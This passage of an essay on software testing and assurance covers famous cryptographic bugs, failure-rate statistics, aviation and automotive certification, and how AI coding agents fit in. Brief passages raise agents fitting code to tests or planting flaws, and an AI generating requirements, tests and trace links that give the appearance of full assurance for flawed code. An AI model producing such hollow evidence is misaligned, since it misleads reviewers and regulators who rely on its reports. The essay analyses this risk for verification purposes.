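At least four of the five finalists had a bug in their submitted code, counting Keccak, Grøstl and the two that failed in 2018. The finalists' submissions were probably among the most closely examined hash programs in the world at the time.

### Randomness, skipped checks, memory and timing

Each hash bug made the program return a wrong hash, crash or run forever, so the right input would have exposed it. Some other famous flaws were harder to see from the output.

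In 2006, a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed a line from its copy of the OpenSSL cryptographic library because a memory-checking tool had flagged it. The line mixed random data into the generator OpenSSL used to make keys. Without it, the generator's only varying input was the process ID, a number Linux gives each running program, which was then at most 32,768. An attacker could generate every possible key of a given type and size in advance and try them all.

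The flaw lasted about 20 months, until May 2008. Every weak key worked normally, so tests that encrypted a message and decrypted it again succeeded. Known-answer tests supply their own random bytes, so they bypass the generator. Creating many keys and looking for duplicates could have exposed the flaw, but a thousand keys made one after another on the same machine might all have been different, because Linux assigns process IDs in order. A tester would have needed tens of thousands of keys from one machine, or a few hundred from different machines.

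A skipped check is easier to test for, if someone thinks of it. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site signs some of the opening messages to prove its identity. Apple's code for checking that signature contained a duplicated line. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```
if (error != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
error = check_signature();
```

The first `goto fail` runs only if there has been an error. The second looks as if it belongs to the same condition, but it always runs, so the program skips the signature check. Since no error has occurred, the program reports success. Anyone able to intercept the connection could impersonate the website. The flaw was on iPhones from September 2012 until February 2014. Tests against legitimate websites passed because their signatures were valid. A single test connection with a bad signature would have exposed the flaw.

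Java had a similar flaw from September 2020 until April 2022. Its programmers had rewritten the code for elliptic-curve signatures from C++ into Java and left out the check that both numbers in an ECDSA signature are nonzero. As a result, Java accepted a signature made of two zeros as valid for any message, from any signer. Throughout those 19 months, Wycheproof, a free public collection of test vectors built from past attacks, included signatures with zeros that would have caught the flaw.

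Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, exposed the contents of a server's memory. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) reports that up to 66% of websites were vulnerable when it became public. The flaw was in how OpenSSL handled "heartbeat" messages, which one computer sends to check that another is still there. Each message contains some data and a number giving the data's length, and the other computer sends the same data back. OpenSSL didn't check the number against the amount of data it had received. Someone could send one byte, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive that byte followed by tens of thousands of bytes from the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys.

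The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL releases from March 2012 to April 2014. A test that stated the true length of the data it sent would get the right reply every time. A test that overstated the length would have revealed the flaw if the tester had a way to notice it, since the server didn't crash. Comparing the length of the reply with the length of the data sent would be enough. The tester could also place the data at the end of a region of memory, so that reading even one byte too many makes the program crash. The Linux kernel's tests for hash functions use the second method.

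KyberSlash, a timing flaw that became public in December 2023, caused no wrong outputs. During decapsulation, the reference implementation of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, divided a number derived from secret data by 3329. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Researchers recovered private keys in minutes or hours by timing decapsulation on a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi 2.

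By then, Kyber had been in NIST's post-quantum competition for six years. The repair replaced a division involving secret data with a multiplication that gives the same result, so the flawed and corrected versions pass the same test vectors. Finding the flaw takes either timing measurements on the right processor or a tool that flags such divisions. Reading the source code may not show whether the compiled program has the flaw, because some compilers make the same replacement automatically, depending on their settings.

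### What the wider record suggests about AI authors

Famous cases aren't necessarily typical. In a 2021 study, Blessing and colleagues collected 312 vulnerabilities published in the US National Vulnerability Database between 2010 and 2020 for eight open-source cryptographic libraries written mainly in C or C++. Only 27.2% were cryptographic problems, such as weak encryption or poor randomness, while 37.2% were memory errors, like Heartbleed. Of the 99 most severe vulnerabilities with a known type, 11 were cryptographic.

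Three years later, the same researchers published a revised study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024). It covered all widely used libraries and put the cryptographic share at 27.5%, almost the same as before. The memory figure rose to 48.4%, but it now measures the share of vulnerabilities in C and C++ libraries that memory errors either caused or made worse. Side channels, which tests of outputs miss, accounted for a further 19.4%.

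The 2021 study also estimated that vulnerabilities lasted a median of 4.18 years from the release of the flawed version to the release of a fix, based on the 201 with usable dates. The real figure is probably higher, since the data exclude flaws that nobody has found yet. The counts also depend heavily on which vulnerabilities each project reports. OpenSSL accounts for 153 of the 312 vulnerabilities, while BoringSSL, Google's version of the same code, has one, which the researchers confirmed was far too low.

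Applications can also misuse a correct library. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues) examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities reported between 2011 and 2014 and found that 83% came from applications misusing cryptographic libraries and 17% from bugs in the libraries themselves. Conformance suites for libraries wouldn't detect this misuse, and a coding agent asked to build an ordinary application is more likely to call a cryptographic library than to write one.

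The bugs in human-written cryptography are a fairly good guide to which mistakes an agent's tests will miss. A test suite with no oversized keys can't detect a missing check for them, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass gets no signal that anything is missing, just as BLAKE's designers got none. The Java case, in which a rewrite lost a check that the old code had, seems especially relevant because translating working code between languages is a natural job to give an agent.

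Predicting how often agents will make each kind of mistake is much harder. Memory errors, the largest group in the survey, could become much rarer if agents write in a language such as Rust, which prevents most of them. Java prevents them too, but that didn't stop the bug in its signature check. In the four OpenSSL versions that Blessing and colleagues examined, programmers introduced about one known vulnerability for every thousand lines they added. There is no good reason to assume the same rate for agents, but even a much lower rate could produce more vulnerabilities in total if agents write many times as much code.

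As far as anyone knows, the recorded bugs were also honest mistakes, so they provide little evidence about code that an agent has fitted to its tests or about planted flaws.

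## How much can a clean test run prove about rare failures?

BLAKE's discarded bytes and Apple's skipped signature check went unnoticed because nobody ran the right kind of test. Other bugs affect so few inputs that billions of tests of the right kind could miss them. We can calculate how likely a test run is to find such a bug, and how much a clean run rules out.

### The odds of finding a rare bug

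Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction *p* of its possible inputs, and a tester picks inputs at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one test exposes the bug is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *n* is much smaller than 1/*p*, this is approximately *np*, so doubling the number of tests roughly doubles the chance of finding the bug.

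| Inputs that fail | 1,000 tests | 1 million tests | 1 trillion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 98% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 2^32 | 2 in 10 million | 2 in 10,000 | almost certain |
| 1 in 2^64 | 5 in 10^17 | 5 in 10^14 | 5 in 100 million |

A 50% chance of finding the last bug would require about 13 quintillion tests, or roughly 400,000 years of testing at a million tests a second.

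Failures this rare arise naturally in arithmetic on large numbers. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main public-key methods before ML-KEM, use numbers of hundreds or thousands of bits, but most processors handle only 64 bits at a time. Programs therefore split each number into blocks and add the blocks from right to left, carrying from one to the next as in school arithmetic.

A program that adds numbers in blocks can lose a carry. With blocks of two decimal digits, consider the sum of 12|99|60 and 00|00|50. The right-hand blocks make 110, so the program writes 10 and carries 1. The middle blocks make 99, and the carry brings that to 100, so it writes 00 and carries 1 again. The answer is 13|00|10. If the programmer forgot that an incoming carry can by itself make a block overflow, the program drops the second carry and returns 12|00|10.

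This goes wrong only if the middle blocks add up to 99 and a carry arrives from the right. Two random two-digit blocks add up to 99 one time in 100. With 64-bit blocks, the equivalent chance is one in 2^64.

### Two carry errors and how people found them

OpenSSL had a carry error in its code for squaring large numbers. According to OpenSSL (2015), the code gave a wrong result for about one random input in 2^64 on one type of 32-bit processor, and one in 2^128 on the affected 64-bit processors. A computer running a trillion random tests a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the error on those 64-bit processors. The survey *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software* (Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne) notes that the bug was in OpenSSL for 10 years.

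People developing libsecp256k1, a cryptographic library for Bitcoin, found the bug while testing their own code. They were checking the library's internal functions against OpenSSL's on random inputs. *libsecp256k1 testing* (2015), a post by one of the developers, explains that some of those inputs were constructed to reach rare corner cases, a technique the developer had used earlier on an audio codec. Some people had said that only an audit could find a very similar mistake that had turned up in other cryptographic code.

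Special inputs can expose rare failures in far fewer tests. In the decimal example, a tester could make each block all 0s, all 9s or random, with equal probability. Two blocks then add up to the maximum at least two times in nine, however long the blocks are. A failure that needed 2^64 ordinary tests now turns up within a few dozen. The tester has to guess what kind of number causes trouble, but not the exact number. The same principle applies to the OpenSSL bug, although it needed a more complicated coincidence.

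Later in 2015, fuzzing found another wrong answer in the same part of OpenSSL, in the code that raises numbers to large powers. Fuzzing Project's *Fuzzing Math* describes that bug and notes that purely random testing would have had no chance of finding the earlier squaring error.

The second carry error was found by accident in 2017, when someone at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, came across a website certificate that Go programs wrongly rejected. Go's subtraction routine for P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, had mishandled a carry. Valsorda's *Go Assembly Mutation Testing* puts the chance of hitting the bug at one in 2^32 for random inputs. That is the chance per subtraction, and checking one signature probably takes more than a thousand subtractions, so the failure rate per signature may have been nearer one in a few million. That would explain how an ordinary certificate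 triggered the bug, and it suggests that a long run of tests on random signatures might have found it.

Steinbach and colleagues collected 53 hard-to-find bugs in public-key code and found that carry errors were among the most common. A disproportionate share of the 53 bugs was in assembly, code written in the processor's own instructions for speed.

In *Hard-to-Find Bugs in a Post-Quantum Age*, Steinbach, Rønne and Großschädl found that carry errors make up more than 30% of the hard-to-find bugs in older cryptography but are nearly absent from post-quantum algorithms. In ML-KEM, one of these algorithms, each coefficient fits easily in one block, so there is nothing to carry into the next. Timing leaks are a bigger problem in post-quantum code.

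### The rule of three

If *n* tests all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With a true failure rate of *p*, the probability that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. This probability drops to 5% when *np* is ln 20, or about 2.996. Rounding up to 3 gives *p* = 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the program was to be bad before testing.

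A clean run of Go's default 10,000 random ML-KEM rounds, taken alone, puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. A clean run of the optional million rounds lowers that bound to about 3 in a million. Lowering it to one in 2^64 would take about 55 quintillion rounds.

The rule works only if the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. After 10,000 four-digit entries without a failure on the flawed door lock, a tester can fairly conclude that it will fail on fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the tenants' entries. That bound doesn't apply to a burglar, who can choose the empty entry every time.

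Go's subtraction bug was dangerous for the same reason. *Squeezing a key through a carry bit*, the abstract of a talk to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reports that the bug affected less than 0.00000003% of subtractions. Adam Langley, a cryptography engineer, thought exploiting the bug was unlikely and "would be a cool paper". Valsorda and Sean Devlin then worked out how to use it to recover an entire private key.

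The attack works against a server that multiplies the same secret number by whatever curve point a client sends. The server processes the secret a few bits at a time, so the intermediate values depend on the point and the bits used so far. An attacker can guess the next few bits and search on their own computer for a point that triggers the bug only if the guess is correct. If the server then fails to compute the right answer, the attacker knows the guess was correct and moves on to the next bits. Go's *Incorrect computation for P-256 curves in crypto/elliptic* (2022) confirms that this attack can recover the full key when used against a method found in popular web token libraries.

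An attacker can't always trigger a bug like this. OpenSSL's developers knew of no way to exploit its squaring error, because either the attacker couldn't control when it happened or the calculation involved no private key. Steinbach and colleagues argue that exploitability depends more on whether an attacker can trigger a bug and see the effect than on how rarely it appears in normal use. The two carry errors are consistent with that, although the OpenSSL bug was also far rarer than the other.

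The special inputs that found the OpenSSL bug were numbers full of 0s and 9s, which are nothing like the numbers in ordinary use. The rule of three therefore can't turn a clean run on them into a valid bound on the ordinary failure rate. These inputs are still the better choice for security code, where finding the bug matters more than estimating how often honest users will hit it.

### Three billion hours

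The software in an aircraft or a reactor usually faces accidents rather than attackers, so random tests can in principle support a bound on its failure rate. This is difficult because the bound has to be very low. A standard target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10^-9 per hour).

Even at this level of reliability, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

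The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to separate tests. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in detail in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a 10^-9 probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

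Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is a reliability growth model, which uses the bugs found so far to predict how reliable the program will become. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each bug is harder to find than the one before, and at ten inputs a second, the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

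The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, no feasible test can establish that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers could easily conclude that the failures were independent.

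Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. They argued that a reasonable person who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without a failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without one. More generally, the chance of surviving a further *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

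Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for only a thousand hours without a failure can expect a million failure-free hours only if they essentially believed in the million hours before the test began. The test adds very little to their confidence.

Confidence in a new program could come partly from the developer's track record. If all *n* earlier projects succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. A coding agent can build up a longer record than a human team, and a thousand flawless programs would give 99.9%. That leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the next program, and it assumes that someone could establish that the first thousand were flawless. The next project must also resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure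 similarity between software projects. A developer that replaces the model behind its agent must also decide how much of the old record still counts.

Most reliability growth models assume that every fix works, but a fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The only way to rule this out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time. When an agent revises its code after every failed test, only the tests run since the last change count toward the rule of three.

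### The replies

Butler and Finelli acknowledged that their argument is weaker for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. If the system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. An emergency shutdown system that acts only when something else goes wrong is a better candidate for this kind of accelerated testing.

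Computers have also become much faster. Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that simulation had made very long test runs feasible in some cases, but argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle is completely trustworthy. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the oracle and the program are based on the same misunderstanding of the specification, another trillion tests won't remove that chance.

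Some engineers object to putting probabilities on design faults. They think demanding such numbers wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves, and they would rather improve development practices. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 10^-9, and use this to defend certifying software without a number. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a reply to statistical claims about software, quotes an aviation standard that gives no guidance on certain reliability models because they had not produced results "in which confidence can be placed".

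Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that people can't settle which practices are better without asking which ones lead to fewer accidents. I think they are right in the limited sense that refusing to state a number doesn't make the risk smaller. The objectors are also right that a precise-looking figure can hide how weak the evidence is.

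It is more constructive to ask how likely a program is to contain no faults than how often it fails. A short program can be correct, in which case its failure rate is zero however long it runs. Clean tests are weak evidence that a program is correct, but careful design and proof can be much stronger evidence. Littlewood and Strigini came to favour giving more weight to this "probability of perfection". They also denied ever having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are very different from an air traffic control network.

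### Changing the code to test the tests

Even if a clean run can't rule out rare failures, the developer can check which parts of the code the tests exercise. Developers usually do this with line coverage, which records the lines that ran during the tests, so any line that isn't recorded is untested.

This works badly for cryptographic code, which has to run in constant time to avoid leaking secrets through timing. The program executes the same instructions for every input, so it can't choose between two calculations. It does both and discards one result.

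Subtraction in a P-256 routine works this way. The answer has to stay between 0 and a fixed number, so the program adds that number if the result would be negative. With 13 as the fixed number, the code for *a* − *b* always calculates both *a* − *b* and *a* − *b* + 13:

| Calculation | Without adding 13 | After adding 13 | Result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 − 4 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| 4 − 9 | −5 | 8 | 8 |

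If every test subtracts a smaller number from a larger one, the program never keeps the second result, so all the tests would pass even if a programmer had typed 14 instead of 13. Line coverage would still be 100%, because both calculations ran every time.

In 2019, Valsorda tried to prevent another bug like the one from 2017 by recording the processor's carry flags while the tests ran, which almost worked. A later prototype, intended for Go 1.26, uses mutation testing. The tool changes one instruction, runs the tests, and checks that at least one fails. If they all pass, no test depends on that instruction working correctly.

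The tool makes two altered versions of each instruction that uses a carry. The first behaves as if there were never a carry, and the second as if there always were. If the tests pass with the first version, they never include a case where the carry matters. An instruction that selects one of two results likewise gets one version that always selects the first and one that always selects the second. The alteration must not change anything else, or a test could fail for an unrelated reason and hide the gap.

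Valsorda first ran the tool on the P-256 code for arm64, a family of processors common in phones. It found instructions that no test depended on, including some in the subtraction routine. The 2017 bug had been in the version of that routine for a different processor, so the routine was still not fully tested after eight years of attention to this type of mistake.

An untested instruction isn't necessarily wrong, and Valsorda reported no new bug. Writing the missing tests was tedious and sometimes very hard, because the input to the whole calculation has to produce a one-in-2^32 coincidence deep inside it. Valsorda saw this as a reason to break the assembly into smaller operations that developers can test separately.

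Mutation testing can only alter existing instructions. If a programmer or an agent leaves out ML-KEM's modulus check, there is no check to mutate, so every mutation could make a test fail while the program still accepts bad keys.

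## What do safety-critical industries require beyond passing tests?

Nobody can test a flight controller for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Aviation authorities therefore also ask for evidence of how developers built and checked the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to provide this evidence. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the standard sets out objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that a developer has met them.

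The requirements increase with the harm a failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Level D software, whose failure would be a minor problem, has 26 objectives, and only two need independent checking.

### A test for every requirement

Engineers break down what the whole system must do into more and more detailed software requirements, until a programmer can turn each one into code. They also keep a record linking every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An inspector can follow these links in either direction to look for unimplemented requirements and code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

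The tests have to come from the requirements. For the door lock, the requirement "exactly four digits" leads to tests with three digits, five digits and none. A tester who worked from the flawed function instead could easily record its wrong answers as correct. Linking each requirement to its code and tests would also help with ML-KEM's modulus check, because random tests can't detect that the check is missing. FIPS 203 requires the check, so somebody would have to point to the code that performs it and to a test with a bad key.

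Where DO-178C requires independence, the people who wrote the software can't review or test it. This is meant to reduce the risk of bias, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

A team that relies on a software tool's output without checking it has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is dependable enough for the job. A team that thoroughly tests the compiled program doesn't normally need to qualify the compiler. If a tool generated level A code that nobody checked, the team would need evidence for the tool nearly as extensive as for the level A software itself.

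### Four tests for three conditions

From level C upwards, the tests must also meet a target for structural coverage, a family of measures that includes line coverage. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Even this requirement would have exposed Apple's duplicated `goto fail`, because the line that checked the signature could never run.

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the subject of a NASA guide by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a fuel pump should run if its power is on (A) and its speed selector reads low (B) or high (C). The rule is "A and (B or C)". Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

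| Test | Power on (A) | Reads low (B) | Reads high (C) | Pump runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C. These tests catch many programming mistakes. Code that used "A and B" would fail test 2, and code that used "A and B and C" would fail test 1. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests.

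Now suppose the selector has a separate electrical contact for each speed. If both contacts are closed at once, the selector is broken and the pump should stop. The requirement should have been "A and exactly one of B and C", but that rule and the wrong one give the same results on all four tests and differ only when all three conditions are true. Adding that case wouldn't help, because the tester would take the expected result from the written requirement, and the test would pass when the pump ran. Somebody has to notice the mistake by thinking about the pump. DO-178C mostly leaves this to separate safety work on the aircraft as a whole.

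### Cars and cryptographic modules

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, is broadly similar. It ranks risks from A to D, with D the most serious, and recommends MC/DC most strongly for D. It also covers tools that generate code from a diagram of the control logic. MISRA (2025), a consortium that publishes guidelines for critical software, says engineers must then run the same test cases through the diagram and the generated code and compare the results. This catches translation errors but misses mistakes in the diagram, because the generated code repeats them.

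FIPS 140-3 is NIST's security standard for cryptographic modules, the libraries or chips that do a product's cryptography. Testing individual algorithms is only one part of validation. Lawlor's slides for the OpenSSL Conference (2025) also list design documents, samples from the source of randomness, and a review of the source code. NIST validates claims that third parties make about a module, rather than doing this work itself (Celi, Calis and colleagues, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*).

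| Scheme | What acceptance attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | The authority accepts the developer's evidence that the software met the objectives for its level | Whether the requirements given to the software team were right; how often the software fails |
| ISO 26262 | The manufacturer, or an assessor it hires, concludes that development followed the standard | Hazards that the engineers did not foresee |
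| FIPS 140-3 | NIST accepts a laboratory's finding that one version of a module meets the standard | Bugs that the laboratory missed; misuse of the module by other software |

Validated modules can still have bugs, as Apple's CoreCrypto did. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has procedures for handling flaws found later and for revoking validations.

The process is also slow. Lawlor counted 236 modules in the queue in late September 2025, and seven validations issued in August and September. At that rate, the queue would have taken more than five years to clear, although NIST planned to review some modules less fully and expected to clear it by mid-2026. A validation process that is slow to handle code from human programmers will have trouble keeping up with agents that write many times as much.

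### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software ran in the units that measured the rocket's motion. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never got that high, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The conversion failed during a calculation that had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, and the unit shut itself down, as its designers had intended for any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error report from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine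 nozzles as far as they would go.

The programmers had known that seven conversions could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, because they believed those values would stay well within range, as they did on Ariane 4. The organisations involved then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the units, so a tester working from those requirements would have had no reason to try it. A test with the new trajectory would have revealed the problem, since a simulation run after the accident with the real software and that trajectory reproduced the failure. A coding agent that copies proven code into a new system could repeat this mistake while every original test still passes.

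Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to make X-rays. The danger was that the strong beam could fire without the target in place.

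In Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the software did not register the change, even though the screen showed the right treatment. The manufacturer could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's staff discovered that it depended on typing speed, so a test that entered the same values more slowly would have passed.

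An overdose in Washington State had a different cause. The software checked the equipment's position only if a one-byte number was not zero. It added 1 to that number on each pass through a loop, so on every 256th pass the number wrapped around to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with nothing in its way. The manufacturer fixed this by setting the number to a constant instead of adding to it.

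An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same typing bug, but its physical interlocks stopped the beam, so the bug caused no known overdoses. The Therac-25's designers relied on software instead. Their safety analysis left out software errors, yet it gave a probability of 10^-11, without justification, that the computer would select the wrong energy. The manufacturer cited 2,700 hours of testing, which turned out to be hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure would only have put the failure rate below about one in 900 hours.

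The Therac-25 and Ariane 5 both predate DO-178C, and the Therac-25's developers did little of what it requires, so neither accident is a fair test of the standard. Ariane 5 is more worrying for anyone who relies on such standards, because its engineers carefully reviewed and tested the units against requirements that left out the new rocket's flight path.

### What regulators have said about AI-written code

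Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published rules specifically for AI-written airborne code. The FAA's circular on DO-178C dates from 2017, and its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's own staff and contractors. An FAA roadmap on AI safety advises treating AI as a tool, not a human, so that responsibility stays clear.

EASA has published more, but mostly about AI that runs inside aviation systems. Its November 2025 proposal covers machine learning, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* notes that generative AI is to be covered later. The closest thing to a position on coding agents is a paragraph on AI tools in a conference paper by EASA (2026). It says a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without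 such checks, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't mention code, but the principle would let a developer use an agent under much the same conditions as an unqualified compiler.

Qualifying the agent itself looks much harder. In *AI-Based Tooling*, presented at a June 2026 workshop on safety-critical Linux, Charrier (2026) asked whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement, and pointed out that probabilistic output fits poorly with a process that depends on predictability. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) considered it infeasible to qualify language models and recommended traceable output and recorded reviews instead.

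Standards bodies have made more progress on AI tools than on the code those tools write. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from the same workshop, refers to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. One part of TS 22440 was still a committee draft in April 2026.

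Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools, reports that MISRA's rules for cars and other embedded systems apply equally to code from language models and code written by people. MISRA relaxes some of its rules for conventional code generators because their output is predictable. NIST appears to have no separate FIPS 140-3 requirements for AI-written cryptographic modules.

### Does authorship matter if all the evidence exists?

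NIST's general advice suggests that code needs the same checks whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) makes no distinction between human-written and AI-generated code, because developers should evaluate all of it before use. DO-178C doesn't rely on programmers being reliable. If the requirements are right and independent people have checked every step, it is hard to see why code would be less safe because an agent wrote it.

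But this argument holds only if the evidence is good. Authorities inspect only a sample of a developer's records, and an agent can produce trace links, review notes and tests very quickly. One use of AI that Charrier lists is writing requirements for existing code. Given the flawed lock's code, an AI might infer the requirement "accept if every digit entered matches the stored code" and write tests for it. Those tests would all pass, with complete trace links and full coverage, but an empty entry would still open the door. The temptation to generate evidence this way is considerable, since a survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* found that many developers consider the cost of MC/DC exorbitant.

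The problem is worse if one model writes the code, the tests and the review, because the same misreading of a requirement may affect all three. The FAA views AI as a tool, so this also means using the same tool three times, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires checks by people who did not write the work.

Human reviewers are also far from fully independent. A reviewer at the next desk may share the author's training, employer and deadline. A new session of the same model, given only the specification, starts without the author's reasoning or any pride in the code.

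*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested this with three small web-style services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its tests five times. Separate verifiers then wrote their own tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The researchers measured how many of 46 faults each set of tests caught. Each fault was a small edit to a correct program.

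| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The session that wrote the code | 85.1% |
| A new session of the same model | 95.4% |
| A model from another company (GPT-5.5) | 85.1% |

The new session did better mainly because the original one had implemented some subtle rules correctly without testing them. In the documents service, for example, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to a user, not a login session. The author got this right every time but never wrote a test that would fail if someone later broke it.

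The GPT-5.5 result doesn't show that using a different company's model is pointless. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have done less work, since it used little more than half as many tokens (units of text) as the new Claude session. More importantly, all 15 original programs were correct, and the model that wrote them never misread the specification. The study therefore couldn't measure whether a second session would have shared a misreading, which is the main worry about using one model for everything.

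New sessions seem well worth using, but these results don't justify counting them as independent reviewers under DO-178C. They may be more useful for questioning the requirements. Sion and April had deliberately left some points in the documents service open, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. When the new session worked in both stages, it raised the empty-key question in all five runs, while the original session and GPT-5.5 never did. A person who knows what the service is for still has to answer that question.

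## What does comparing several implementations reveal?

A new session of a model can write better tests, but someone still has to work out the correct output for each one. Differential testing avoids most of that work because a person only has to check the inputs on which two implementations disagree.

Much of what researchers know about comparing implementations comes from testing compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. The best-documented findings from using this method on a large program written by AI agents also come from a compiler.

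### From a disagreement to a bug

Csmith generates random C programs. The tester compiles each program with two compilers, runs both results, and compares their output. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has probably miscompiled the program, meaning that it produced code that behaves differently from the source code. A miscompilation is worse than a compiler crash because the programmer gets no warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs after three years of using Csmith. Every compiler they tested silently miscompiled some valid programs.

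A random program that exposes a bug can be very long, and most of it has nothing to do with the bug. A tool called a reducer deletes pieces of the program and keeps each deletion after which the implementations still disagree. Usually only a few lines remain, which a person can read.

Several failures can have the same cause, so nobody knows how many bugs there are until someone reduces and diagnoses the failures. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a fuzzer, written entirely by AI, that took three days to find 40 programs miscompiled by ptxas, part of Nvidia's software for its graphics chips. Some of the 40 probably failed because of the same bug.

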